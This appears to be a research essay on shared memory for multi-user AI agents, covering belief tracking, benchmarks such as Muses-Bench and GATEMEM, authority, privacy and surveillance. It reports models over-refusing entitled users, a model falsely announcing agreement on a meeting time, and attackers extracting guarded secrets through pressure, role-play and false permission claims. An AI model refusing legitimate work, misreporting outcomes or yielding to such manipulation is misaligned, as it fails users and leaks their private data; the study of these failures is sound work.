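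Factual disputes need different handling because a user's statement shows what they believe but doesn't settle what is true. Suppose Ana says the client's contract requires weekly reports, and Ben says it requires daily ones. The agent should record both beliefs and leave its own entry about the contract open until it has better evidence, such as the contract itself.

The latest statement is an unreliable guide to the facts. For GroupMemBench, Yang and colleagues told a model to insert subtle errors into the conversations, such as outdated information, and to write them "with full confidence". An agent that always believed the newest message would accept many of them. Workplace records in different programs can also contradict each other. *MEMTRACK*, a benchmark that combines Slack messages with project-tracking and code records, includes such conflicts among other difficulties. The best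 model tested on it, GPT-5, scored 60% for correctness.

Caro's message is second-hand, so unless Ben has asked Caro to speak for him, the agent should store it as Caro's claim about Ben and leave Ben's request unchanged. The claim may well be true, and it may not contradict the request, since people often accept arrangements they wouldn't have chosen. If Ben confirms it, the agent can update his record.

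### A theory with one believer

Philosophers and computer scientists have a classical theory of how beliefs should change. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known as AGM after their initials. It describes one believer, whose belief set $K$ contains everything the believer accepts and everything that follows logically from it. When the believer learns $p$, the revised set is $K * p$. Two of the theory's requirements are

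$$p \in K * p, \qquad \text{and if } \neg p \notin K, \text{ then } K * p = K + p.$$

Under the first, the believer accepts the new information, $p$. Under the second, if $p$ doesn't contradict the believer's existing beliefs, $K$, the believer adds $p$ and whatever follows from $p$ and $K$ together. If $p$ does contradict $K$, the believer has to give up enough old beliefs to remove the contradiction, and should keep as many of the others as possible.

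Let $w$ mean that reports should be weekly and $d$ that they should be daily, and suppose the believer knows they can't be both. After Ana's first message, $K$ contains $w$. When Ben asks for daily reports, the revised set must contain $d$, so $w$ must be removed. AGM applied to a group in this way behaves like the overwriting memory.

We can record who holds each view by writing $B_a\,w$ for Ana's and $B_b\,d$ for Ben's. These two statements don't contradict each other, so AGM keeps both. It dropped Ana's view earlier only because the notation left out the holders' names, which made the two views conflict.

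Recording who said what isn't enough when Ana changes her mind. On June 10, $B_a\,d$ replaces $B_a\,w$, and the resulting set doesn't record that she ever wanted weekly reports. The old record was correct when it was made but is now out of date. Logicians distinguish this case, updating beliefs because the world has changed, from revising beliefs about an unchanged world. If records are dated, the agent can keep both "Ana wanted weekly reports on June 1" and "Ana wanted daily reports on June 10".

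Second-hand reports expose another limit. If the new information is "Ben is fine with weekly", AGM requires the agent to believe it. If it is "Caro says Ben is fine with weekly", the agent can accept it safely but still has to decide whether Caro is right. AGM doesn't help with that decision, because it begins with information the believer has already chosen to accept. (Some later theories allow the believer to reject it.)

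### Version chains

SpeakerMem-R1, the speaker-centered system from Zheng and colleagues, keeps old versions in a similar way. When Ana changes her mind, the language model that writes the notes should identify her existing record and supply the new content. Ordinary code then creates a new record, copies the holder and source from the old one, and links the two, forming a version chain from "weekly" to "daily".

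If someone asks what Ana wanted on June 5, the newest version would give the wrong answer. The search-planning instructions call for fetching the whole chain of versions when in doubt, because extra history does less harm than a missing earlier version.

Other instructions preserve disagreements. When people disagree, the writer has to create separate records instead of updating one. The answering prompt also keeps individual views apart from group decisions. In its example, a group's decision to have a dinner doesn't mean that the person who wanted a party has changed their mind.

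Caro's report could still cause an error. The writer is supposed to file it separately, with Caro as the source, but it is also supposed to update any existing record about the same person and topic if a view has changed. If it updates Ben's record, the code copies Ben's name as the source. The chain then shows Ben himself saying that he is fine with weekly reports. The original message would reveal the mistake, but only if the agent checked it.

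The code checks that the old record exists, but it doesn't check whether the new speaker may speak for the record's holder. For personal records, it could reject any update that doesn't come from the old record's source. That rule would be too strict for group decisions, because one member may announce a decision and another may announce a change to it.

### Why do update scores differ so much?

In GroupMemBench, HippoRAG scored highest on questions about changed decisions, at 27.1%. BM25 keyword search scored 25.2% and Mem0 scored 4.7%. These percentages imply that there were 107 questions and that the methods answered 29, 27 and 5 correctly, so HippoRAG led BM25 by only two questions.

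The program that generated the conversations had the people in them reverse 352 earlier decisions. Each question is about a documented change, such as a new deadline, and the correct answer may be the current decision, the reason for the change or the earlier decision. A memory that overwrites old decisions can't supply the earlier one, and a memory that keeps both may return the outdated decision when the asker wants the current one. The published scores don't separate these three kinds of question.

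Yang and colleagues attribute Mem0's score to appending new statements next to obsolete ones. They think Hindsight, which scored 17.8%, preserved old decisions when it merged several messages into one note. They also criticize existing memory systems for overwriting. Keeping old information or overwriting it could cause wrong answers, but the scores can't show which one did. *MemOps* (2026) similarly points out that several benchmarks test updates by asking questions afterward, so they don't directly measure whether the system updated its memory correctly.

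On EverMemBench's update questions, scores range from 30.6% to 84.7%.

| System | Correct answers to update questions |
|---|---|
| MemoBase | 30.6% |
| Zep | 43.7% |
| MemOS | 45.1% |
| Mem0 | 51.9% |
| RippleMem | 59.0% |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 80.2% |
| EverOS | 84.7% |

These figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who added their own result to a public leaderboard run by EverMind. EverMind researchers also created EverMemBench and EverOS. All the systems used GPT-4.1 mini to answer.

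The answer format explains part of the difference between the benchmarks. GroupMemBench requires the model to write an answer, while EverMemBench's update questions are multiple choice with four options. *RippleMem* (2026) describes the scoring as an exact match with the correct option. Guessing would therefore score about 25%, not far below MemoBase. If a system gets a share $k$ of the questions right without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. Mem0's 51.9% would then correspond to a $k$ of about 36%, still far above 4.7%.

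Answering the questions also requires different information. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a company changes the tool it uses to test and release software, and the model must choose the right tool for a service created after the change. It needs to know the current rule, but not why the rule changed or when somebody proposed the change. The old rule might still apply to older services, so here too the model has to work out which cases the new rule covers. GroupMemBench's selection process also favored hard questions.

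SpeakerMem-R1, which uses version chains, had mixed results on GroupMemBench's update questions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it answered 33.6% correctly, compared with 23.4% for BM25. With GPT-5.6-luna, it scored 26.2% and BM25 scored 27.1%, a difference of one question. Zheng and colleagues did not test SpeakerMem-R1 without the chains, so the chains' contribution to these scores is unknown.

### Do the benchmarks test disagreements?

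GroupMemBench's update questions are a weak test of whether a system remembers different users' conflicting preferences. The paper's introduction says that this category "maintains incompatible preferences across users", but its description of how the questions were built says that each one is based on a documented change of decision. In the reports example, such a question might test whether the agent knows what the team chose after reversing its decision, but not whether it remembers that Ana wanted weekly reports and Ben wanted daily ones. A system that kept only the team's latest decision could answer many of these questions without remembering any individual preferences.

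SocialMemBench has a more direct test, which asks for each member's position on the same subject, such as five neighbors' views on a parking scheme. It has only 22 such questions, and LangMem had the best score in Owolabi's main test, 0.15. GPT-4o mini scored 0.12 even with the full conversation, so the low scores mainly show that it had trouble listing everyone's views and don't establish that memory systems lose people's preferences.

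The benchmark also has questions about changed preferences (262), group decisions (81) and exceptions to group norms (54). All scores below use GPT-4o mini.

| What the model received | Changed preferences | Group decisions | Exceptions to norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Search over original messages | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Subject-Mem | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Social Memory Graph (SMG) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
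| LangMem | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Graphiti | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Mem0 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Cognee | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

An answer about a changed preference must give the old preference, the new one and the cause of the change to get full marks. In one chat, Devon asks whether Priya used to run half-marathons. Priya replies, "i did. moved on." She later mentions a stress fracture and says she now plays a team sport. An answer drawn from a memory that keeps only "Priya plays volleyball" would get about a third of the marks.

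Owolabi blames the low scores on overwriting. SMG was supposed to prevent this by linking each new preference to the one it replaced, but it scored less than half as high as Subject-Mem, which has no such links and never overwrites a fact. A link helps only if the model that writes the memory detects that two statements are about the same changing preference. Priya's case is difficult because neither of her replies mentions running by name.

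The results for SMG's dissent links are better but not conclusive. SMG scored highest, at 0.70, on the group-decision questions, which often concern someone who goes along with a plan but shows reluctance. However, its confidence interval (0.58 to 0.80) overlaps heavily with Graphiti's (0.49 to 0.74). On questions about exceptions to norms, SMG did no better than Subject-Mem, which doesn't record dissent separately.

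The questions about decisions and exceptions are also multiple choice, and the options may give some answers away. Cognee scored 0.58 on group decisions but averaged 0.12 over all questions. Running the same questions without memory would show how many a model can answer from the options alone.

Zheng and colleagues later ran these questions with newer models. Each cell below gives the percentage correct with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, followed by GPT-5.6-luna.

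| Method | Changed preferences | Group decisions | Exceptions to norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 68.3 / 69.8 | 51.9 / 79.0 | 53.7 / 66.7 |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 56.1 / 56.9 | 70.4 / 72.8 | 53.7 / 53.7 |
| HippoRAG | 47.7 / 51.9 | 71.6 / 77.8 | 48.1 / 61.1 |
| A-Mem | 45.0 / 32.1 | 76.5 / 63.0 | 51.8 / 38.9 |
| BM25 | 20.6 / 16.8 | 24.7 / 33.3 | 25.9 / 37.0 |

SpeakerMem-R1 beat the other memory systems with both models on changed preferences, where version chains should help most. On group decisions, HippoRAG did slightly better with both models, even though it has no special records for decisions or dissent. Full context was the best method for changed preferences, so a team with a short history may not need version chains.

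### What else does a change affect?

A changed fact can make other records wrong or uncertain, even when nobody mentions them. Suppose Caro writes the team's weekly reports, and the team has agreed that Dana will take over if the reports become daily. If the team switches to daily reports, the agent should conclude that Dana now writes them. Suppose the team also reviews each weekly report on Fridays. Nobody has said what happens to this meeting after the switch, so the agent should treat it as uncertain.

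Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, tested both kinds of consequence. If a fact $v$ depends on another fact whose new value is $x$, the correct value of $v$ after the change is

$$v^* = \begin{cases} \varphi_v(x) & \text{if the conversation gives a rule } \varphi_v, \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{if it gives no rule.} \end{cases}$$

The researchers call the case with a rule "Cascade" and the case without one "Absence". They generated 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens each, half about personal life and half about software projects. A system got credit only if it answered correctly both before and after the change, so it couldn't score by always answering "uncertain".

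The six memory systems averaged 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence, but 35% on listing all the past values of one changing fact. They averaged 17% on forgetting a fact at a user's request, which counted as a success if the system could recall the fact before the request and stopped reporting it afterward. The forgetting result matters for version chains because a system that keeps history also needs a way to remove it on request.

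Most systems had stored both the rule and the change. BM25 and Graphiti didn't retrieve the change. Dense retrieval and Mem0 did, but the answering model, GPT-4.1 mini, still gave the old value. When the researchers told the model to find the rule and check whether its condition had changed before answering, dense retrieval's score rose to 34% on Cascade and 42% on Absence. However, these instructions told the model how to solve the problem, and they made it worse at recalling exact wording.

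The largest improvement came from working out the consequences of a change when it arrived. One system kept its notes in a single text file that a language model could edit. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the editor, it scored 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in a test of 20 histories. Opus recorded which facts depended on which, and when one changed, it looked for the facts that depended on it and corrected them. Using Opus cost about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1 mini. It also reduced the score for listing past values from 70% to 20%.

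Opus didn't help Mem0 or Graphiti in this way, because their extraction removed the wording that connected one fact to another. For example, "Dana will write the reports if they become daily" is useful only if the stored memory keeps the condition.

MEME doesn't test whose beliefs should change. In a shared memory, a change should update only the records it affects. If Ben misses a switch to daily reports, as he missed the new launch date, the record of his belief should stay the same. Ana's change of mind on June 10 shouldn't affect who writes the reports, because that depends on the team's decision rather than her preference.

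## How should the agent answer when users disagree or may not see each other's information?

Suppose Ana asks the agent to send a progress report today, and Caro asks it to wait until Friday. Even if the agent knows exactly who asked for what and what the team decided, it still has to either send the report today or wait. If Ana told the agent her reason in private, it also has to decide how much of that reason it can share with Caro.

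### A conflict as a sum of weighted interests

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang and colleagues (a different team from GroupMemBench's) write the choice as an optimization problem. Each user $i$ has an authority level $p_i$, a private context $C_i$, and a function $U_i$ that measures how well an action $a$ serves that user. The agent should choose the action that gives

$$\max_{a \in F} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a; C_i, p_i),$$

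where $w_i$ is the priority of user $i$ and $F$ is the set of permitted actions. A policy determines $F$. It can rule out serving a junior user at the expense of a senior one whose request conflicts, and it can rule out revealing private information to people without permission.

The weights matter a lot. On June 2 in the reports example, Ana wanted weekly reports and Ben wanted daily ones. Suppose they rate three schedules out of 10.

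| | Weekly | Twice a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights, the totals are 10 for weekly reports, 12 for twice a week and 10 for daily, so the agent should send reports twice a week. If Ana's weight is three times Ben's, the totals are 26, 24 and 12, so it should send them weekly. Ben can get daily reports by exaggerating his preference. If he rates daily reports 10 and everything else 0, the totals with equal weights are 8, 6 and 11.

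So someone has to supply the weights and a reason to think Ana's 8 and Ben's 9 are on the same scale. Yang and colleagues leave both problems to future work. Their tests fix the rule in advance and check whether a model follows it, so the results don't show whether the rule is a good one.

### Do models follow the rule they are given?

The benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three parts. In the part on instructions, between 2 and 10 users make requests, and the model must favor the user with higher authority when requests conflict. Some scenarios test whether the model accepts the right requests, and others test whether it carries them out correctly. In the part on access, the model guards a secret, such as a password, and has a list of people who may see it. People not on the list try to get the secret through pressure, role-play or false claims of permission. In the last part, the model schedules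 a meeting for people whose calendars conflict.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows six of them, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Accepting the right requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets from others | Serving authorized users | Successful meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
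| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

The better models are good at working out whose requests to accept when the ranking is explicit. GPT-5.2 scored badly here mainly because it accepted only 46% of the requests it could have satisfied together. A shared agent can therefore fail its users by treating compatible requests as conflicting.

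Accuracy at carrying out requests fell when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3 dropped only from 94% to 91%. In a control experiment on the scenarios with conflicts, four models received only the requests from the users with the highest authority, one user at a time. This raised the accuracy of two weaker models, by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse. For those two models, the scenarios with conflicts were apparently harder for some reason other than the disagreement.

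Yang and colleagues suggest that models may favor users who write assertively or whose roles appear most often, but they didn't test either idea. They did test job titles, using a version of the scenarios in which the most junior title had the highest authority and the instructions explained that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models followed the stated authority as well as they had in the original scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, so it seems to rely partly on an assumption that senior people outrank junior ones. The confidence interval for this drop runs from about 1 to 12 points, so the effect could be small. Still, an agent that makes this assumption could wrongly side with senior colleagues over a junior employee who owns a product launch.

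Scheduling was the hardest task. In one failure, a participant named Rupert said he could attend on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too. Newer models do better, but even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of the cases.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from dealing with several people at once. When a single organizer spoke for everyone, using the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested. (The users were themselves simulated by a language model, and a weaker simulator lowered the success rates, so the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as predictions for real offices.)

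### Ask, obey, compromise, vote or report?

Muses-Bench supplies the rule, but real teams often haven't agreed on one. The agent then has several options, and the best one depends on what people disagree about.

Asking is the safest choice when the action is hard to undo. If Ana wants the client's report sent today and Caro wants to hold it until Friday, asking them both takes a few minutes, but the agent can't unsend the report. Asking can also reveal information that nobody has recorded, such as an error that Caro is still correcting. But an agent that asks about everything is a nuisance, and some disagreements will continue after it has asked. The agent can also reveal private information in the question. If it asks Ben, "Ana has a hospital appointment on Friday, so could you do Thursday?", he learns about the appointment when he only needs to know that Ana is unavailable on Friday.

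Following the person with authority is quick and predictable, and it matches how most workplaces make decisions. But the agent needs to know who is in charge of the matter in question, and rank is only a rough guide to that. Yang and colleagues warn that ranking users by seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities. They recommend basing authority on ownership, delegation and consent, under explicit rules that people can inspect, and letting users contest the agent's decision. Authority also can't settle questions of fact, such as what a contract requires.

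Splitting the difference works for quantities that people can divide without much loss, such as a budget or the length of a meeting. It would have given Ana and Ben a schedule they both found tolerable. It often fails with dates. If a venue is free only on May 3 and May 10, a launch halfway between them suits nobody. People who expect a compromise also have a reason to start with extreme demands.

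A vote gives everyone equal influence and suits matters of taste that affect everyone similarly, but it may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three people rank three places for lunch.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Luigi's | Noodle bar | Café |
| Ben | Noodle bar | Café | Luigi's |
| Caro | Café | Luigi's | Noodle bar |

Two of the three prefer Luigi's to the noodle bar, two prefer the noodle bar to the café, and two prefer the café to Luigi's. This is called the Condorcet paradox. If the agent holds the votes in pairs, the order determines the result. If the first vote is between Luigi's and the noodle bar, the café wins overall, but if it is between the noodle bar and the café, Luigi's does. An agent that organizes the votes can therefore influence the outcome even if it has no preference of its own.

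A majority also shouldn't override somebody's safety. If Ben is allergic to nuts, a vote for peanut sauce shouldn't settle what the agent orders for him. In the notation above, his allergy belongs in $F$, the limits on permitted actions, not among the preferences the agent adds up. The agent also shouldn't cast people's votes from memory, because a stored preference may be out of date, and people often vote for the option they think is fairer over the one they personally prefer.

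Presenting both views is usually right when someone asks a question and the agent doesn't have to act. "Ana says the contract requires weekly reports, and Ben says daily; I haven't seen the contract" is accurate and useful. If the agent had the contract, presenting both views would make a settled fact look like a matter of opinion. It also doesn't help when the report is due in an hour and the agent must decide whether to send it.

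A sensible default is for the agent to check first whether the requests really conflict, then apply any limits such as allergies and permissions. Next, it should follow any decision already made by the team or the person responsible. If no one has decided, the agent should ask before doing anything with serious consequences, and otherwise choose something easy to reverse and tell everyone affected. I expect most disputes in a team chat to end at one of the earlier steps, although nobody seems to have measured this.

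### What do developers tell their models?

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with a level of authority. OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

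These levels separate a user from a developer, but Ana and Ben are both users, so the levels alone don't rank one above the other. The developer can specify who has authority, for instance with an instruction that Ana decides the launch date and Ben decides the budget. This is probably the most practical solution available now. It gives the model an explicit rule, and the better models in Muses-Bench followed such rules well. It also lets authority vary by subject.

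The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the business that deploys Claude to specify how to prioritize different users. One user may have authority over a project's design and another over its resources. Anthropic compares this to the norms of a complex human organization.

The new Model Spec also covers what the model remembers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the update, reports that a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. This is plainly right when there is only one user. If Ana usually likes mornings but asks for 3 p.m. today, she should get 3 p.m. But if Ben asks for a meeting with Ana at 3 p.m., his request is explicit and her liking for mornings is only remembered, so the rule, taken literally, would favor Ben every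 time he spoke first. The agent should ask Ana before booking, and the Model Spec calls for questions when a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive. In OpenAI's example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should stop and ask if the bank details have changed.

KIberblick notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so tests are needed to establish whether they do.

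### Using a fact without revealing it

Shared memory is useful because it lets the agent combine what people have told it separately. If Ana has said she is away on Friday and Ben has said he is away on Thursday, an agent that knows both can immediately propose Wednesday. In Muses-Bench, most models were less successful at scheduling when people gave their constraints only on request, with GLM-5.3's success rate falling from 85% to 75%. Separate stores protect people better but remove this advantage, since an agent using only Ben's store would propose Friday, when Ana is away.

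An agent can sometimes act on a private fact without disclosing it. For example, it can avoid scheduling a meeting on Friday without explaining that Ana has a hospital appointment. But its actions can still reveal information. If it turns down every Friday for three months, Ben may guess that Ana has a regular commitment.

The Model Spec addresses the same problem under the name contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example, in which a user who told ChatGPT in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy, even if that is why she wants to change.

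The asker in this example already knows the secret, and the risk comes from the people who will read the result. A shared agent therefore has to consider its whole audience. Let $R(m)$ be the set of people who may see stored item $m$, and let $V$ be everyone who will see the answer. The agent may state $m$ openly only if

$$V \subseteq R(m).$$

$V$ contains only Ben in a private chat with him, but every member in a channel. If Ben asks "When is my review?" in a channel, the agent may therefore need to send him the answer privately.

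The condition gets harder to apply when memory systems rewrite messages. If a summary combines items $m_1$ to $m_n$ and nobody has checked which parts it reveals, the safe rule is that only people who may see all of them may see the summary:

$$R(\text{summary}) = R(m_1) \cap \dots \cap R(m_n).$$

A summary of ten public messages and one private remark by Ana would then be visible only to Ana. As a system merges more messages, it can safely show less to anyone, unless it also keeps the original messages and a list of who may read each one.

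### GateMem: usefulness, secrecy and deletion in one score

*GATEMEM* (2026) is the most direct test of this problem. It has 91 simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. Each averages 13 people and 223 messages, in which facts and permissions change and people ask the agent to forget things. The test pauses the histories at 2,218 checkpoints, where someone asks the agent a question. The agent has the asker's identity and the access rules.

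In about a third of the checkpoints, the asker is entitled to a full answer. In about another third, the agent must withhold some or all of the information. The rest concern something that a user asked the agent to delete, and the correct response is that the agent has no memory of it.

The overall score is

$$S = U(1-A)(1-F).$$

$U$ is the share of legitimate questions that the agent answers fully and correctly, $A$ is the share of access questions on which it breaks the rules, and $F$ is the share of deletion questions that it fails. An agent scores zero if it refuses everything ($U = 0$) or tells everybody everything ($A = 1$).

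With the whole history to read, GPT-5.4 in the hospitals had $U = 0.914$, $A = 0.104$ and $F = 0.023$. Its score is

$$0.914 \times 0.896 \times 0.977 \approx 0.80.$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the offices was almost as useful, with $U = 0.883$, but it had $A = 0.690$ and $F = 0.649$. That gives

$$0.883 \times 0.310 \times 0.351 \approx 0.10.$$

A plain average of the three parts would give Gemini 0.51, a mediocre score for an agent that is unusable because it broke the access rules two times out of three. If the three kinds of error are independent, $S$ is the chance that the agent handles one question of each kind correctly.

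$A$ and $F$ count wrong types of response as well as leaks, so the figures are upper limits on how often the agent leaked information. For example, if someone asks about a deleted phone number and the agent answers "I can't share that", it reveals no number but still fails, because it refused instead of reporting that it had no memory of the number.

The table shows percentage scores averaged over the four settings. "Search with access rules" adds permission information to the stored messages and uses it during the search.

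| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 70 | 65 | 56 | 27 |
| Search over original messages | 41 | 37 | 32 | 10 |
| Search with access rules | 34 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| A-Mem | 38 | 37 | 29 | 11 |
| REMem, with repeated searches | 33 | 27 | 24 | 11 |
| Mem0 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 11 |

Full context clearly performed best with every model, but the histories are only about 5,200 tokens each. GroupMemBench's conversations are about 500 times as long, which rules out using full context there.

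The memory systems fell short mostly on usefulness. With GPT-5.4 in the hospitals, Mem0 fully answered only 38% of the legitimate questions, compared with 91% for full context. The memory systems weren't better at protecting restricted information either. Mem0 broke the access rules on 28% of the relevant questions in the hospitals, compared with 10% for full context.

Adding access rules to the search reduced violations but often made the agent less helpful. In the same hospitals, violations fell from 25% to 11%, but useful answers also fell from 65% to 37%. When one pharmacist asked for a patient's current medication, the agent wrongly replied that the pharmacist had no access. The rules worked much better in the offices, where violations fell from 30% to 20%, useful answers rose slightly, and the method narrowly beat full context. Their benefit seems to depend on how well they fit the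 setting.

Deletion requests are harder to follow when the agent relies on search. In the schools, GPT-5.4 failed 33% of the deletion questions when it searched the messages and 8% when it read everything, probably because a search can find the original fact and miss the later request to forget it. The obvious remedy is to delete the message and every note or summary made from it. *GATEMEM* tests only what the agent reveals, not whether the data is gone.

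An agent that still has the deleted message can pass the benchmark by saying it has no memory of it, but this misleads the user. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's rules forbid a model from claiming that something is stored, deleted or forgotten unless it knows this. Actually deleting the message satisfies both the benchmark and the rules.

Leaks came more often from askers with some connection to the case than from blunt requests, which caused few of them. A relative of a patient named Ortega asked, "Is this the Ortega patient with dermatology, or is this the STI chart?" The agent using A-Mem classed its reply as partly withheld, yet the reply linked the patient to the chart for sexually transmitted infections. Even a refusal can confirm that a secret exists. If the agent normally answers "I have nothing on that" but tells Ben "I can't discuss Ana's warning", Ben learns that Ana has had one.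 It is safer for the agent to give the same reply, such as "I can't discuss personnel matters", whether or not there is anything to hide.

### Can an agent be both discreet and helpful?

In Muses-Bench, the models that best protected private information often refused users who were entitled to an answer. With several users present, GPT-5.2 never leaked, but it served authorized users only 61% of the time. When the researchers tested each model with one user at a time, GPT-5.2 served authorized users 99.5% of the time but broke the rules in 32% of cases when that user was an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less with one user than in a group. So testing a model with one user at a time doesn't show how well it will protect private information in a group.

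Agents also get worse at keeping secrets as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for keeping secrets fell from 98.6 at its first reply to 77.8 at its last, after up to ten rounds. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly said it couldn't give access to a vault while revealing the session ID the attacker wanted.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that represent one person in a conversation with another, such as a seller's agent talking to a buyer. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that makes calls on customers' behalf.) The agent can fail by revealing the seller's minimum price, whether in conversation or in an advertisement it drafts, by hinting that the seller is in a hurry, or by giving in to pressure. It also fails if it refuses the seller's reasonable requests.

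Of 13 models, nine failed in at most 19.5% of cases and three in at least 53.6%. Those three leaked only 3% of the time, but they refused or missed legitimate requests 67% of the time. Li and Shi tried to improve the results with a seven-rule prompt and with extra training, but fewer leaks came with more refusals. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench give some reason to doubt that, since it scored above 90 both for keeping secrets and for serving authorized users. Muses-Bench is a different test, but on it a better model improved on both counts.

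Ana and Ben are both users of the shared agent, so it also can't be loyal to only one of them. It can keep Ana's secret from Ben, but it shouldn't lie to him or work against him on her behalf.

The most reliable protection is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, check the list of permitted readers before the search. The model then never receives Ana's secret when Ben asks, so it can't reveal it however hard he presses. Yang and colleagues also recommend access checks outside the model. Such a check depends on correct identities, so it won't help when Ben uses a tablet logged in as Ana. It also prevents the agent from avoiding Ana's Fridays on Ben's behalf without revealing why, unless the code passes on a reduced fact such as "Ana is unavailable".

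### Personal memory in group chats

Most products keep private and group memory separate. When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it kept each person's private memory out of them, and ChatGPT saved no new memories from the group. This prevents the pregnancy from coming up in front of colleagues. But ChatGPT also can't use what it knows about Ben's allergy when the group plans a dinner, so Ben has to mention it again.

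Claude Tag's notes for each channel suit teamwork better, because the agent remembers what the channel decided. But the channel's members can change, so someone who joins in June may be able to ask about remarks people made to a smaller group in March. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the members expected when they wrote, which a list of channel members doesn't show.

A middle course would let each person choose which facts to share with a group. Ben could share only his allergy with the dinner chat. This takes some effort from users, but it lets the person whom the information concerns decide.

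### Records of belief as a means of surveillance

An agent that is good at tracking beliefs would also be good at monitoring employees. If it can tell Ben what he missed, it can also tell his manager that he missed it. The manager could ask "Who disagreed with me this quarter?" or "Who is unhappy with the new policy?", and the agent could answer from the same records without the manager reading any messages.

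Access rules based on authority don't prevent this, because the manager may well have permission to read the channel. The harm comes from compiling the messages. People accept that colleagues will see a grumpy remark in March, but few expect a searchable record of every reservation they have expressed. Much of that record would also be guesswork. If a model wrongly infers from a short reply that Ben resents the decision, the mistake could damage his career without his ever hearing about it.

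Some limits would help protect employees without making the agent useless. The agent could record positions on the team's work but not moods or attitudes. It could let people see, correct and delete what it has stored about them, and tell them when somebody asks for a summary of their views. It could also decline to rank or list employees by loyalty or dissent, whoever asks. An employer that wants surveillance can switch most of these limits off, so employees' protection depends more on workplace rules and the law than on the memory's design.
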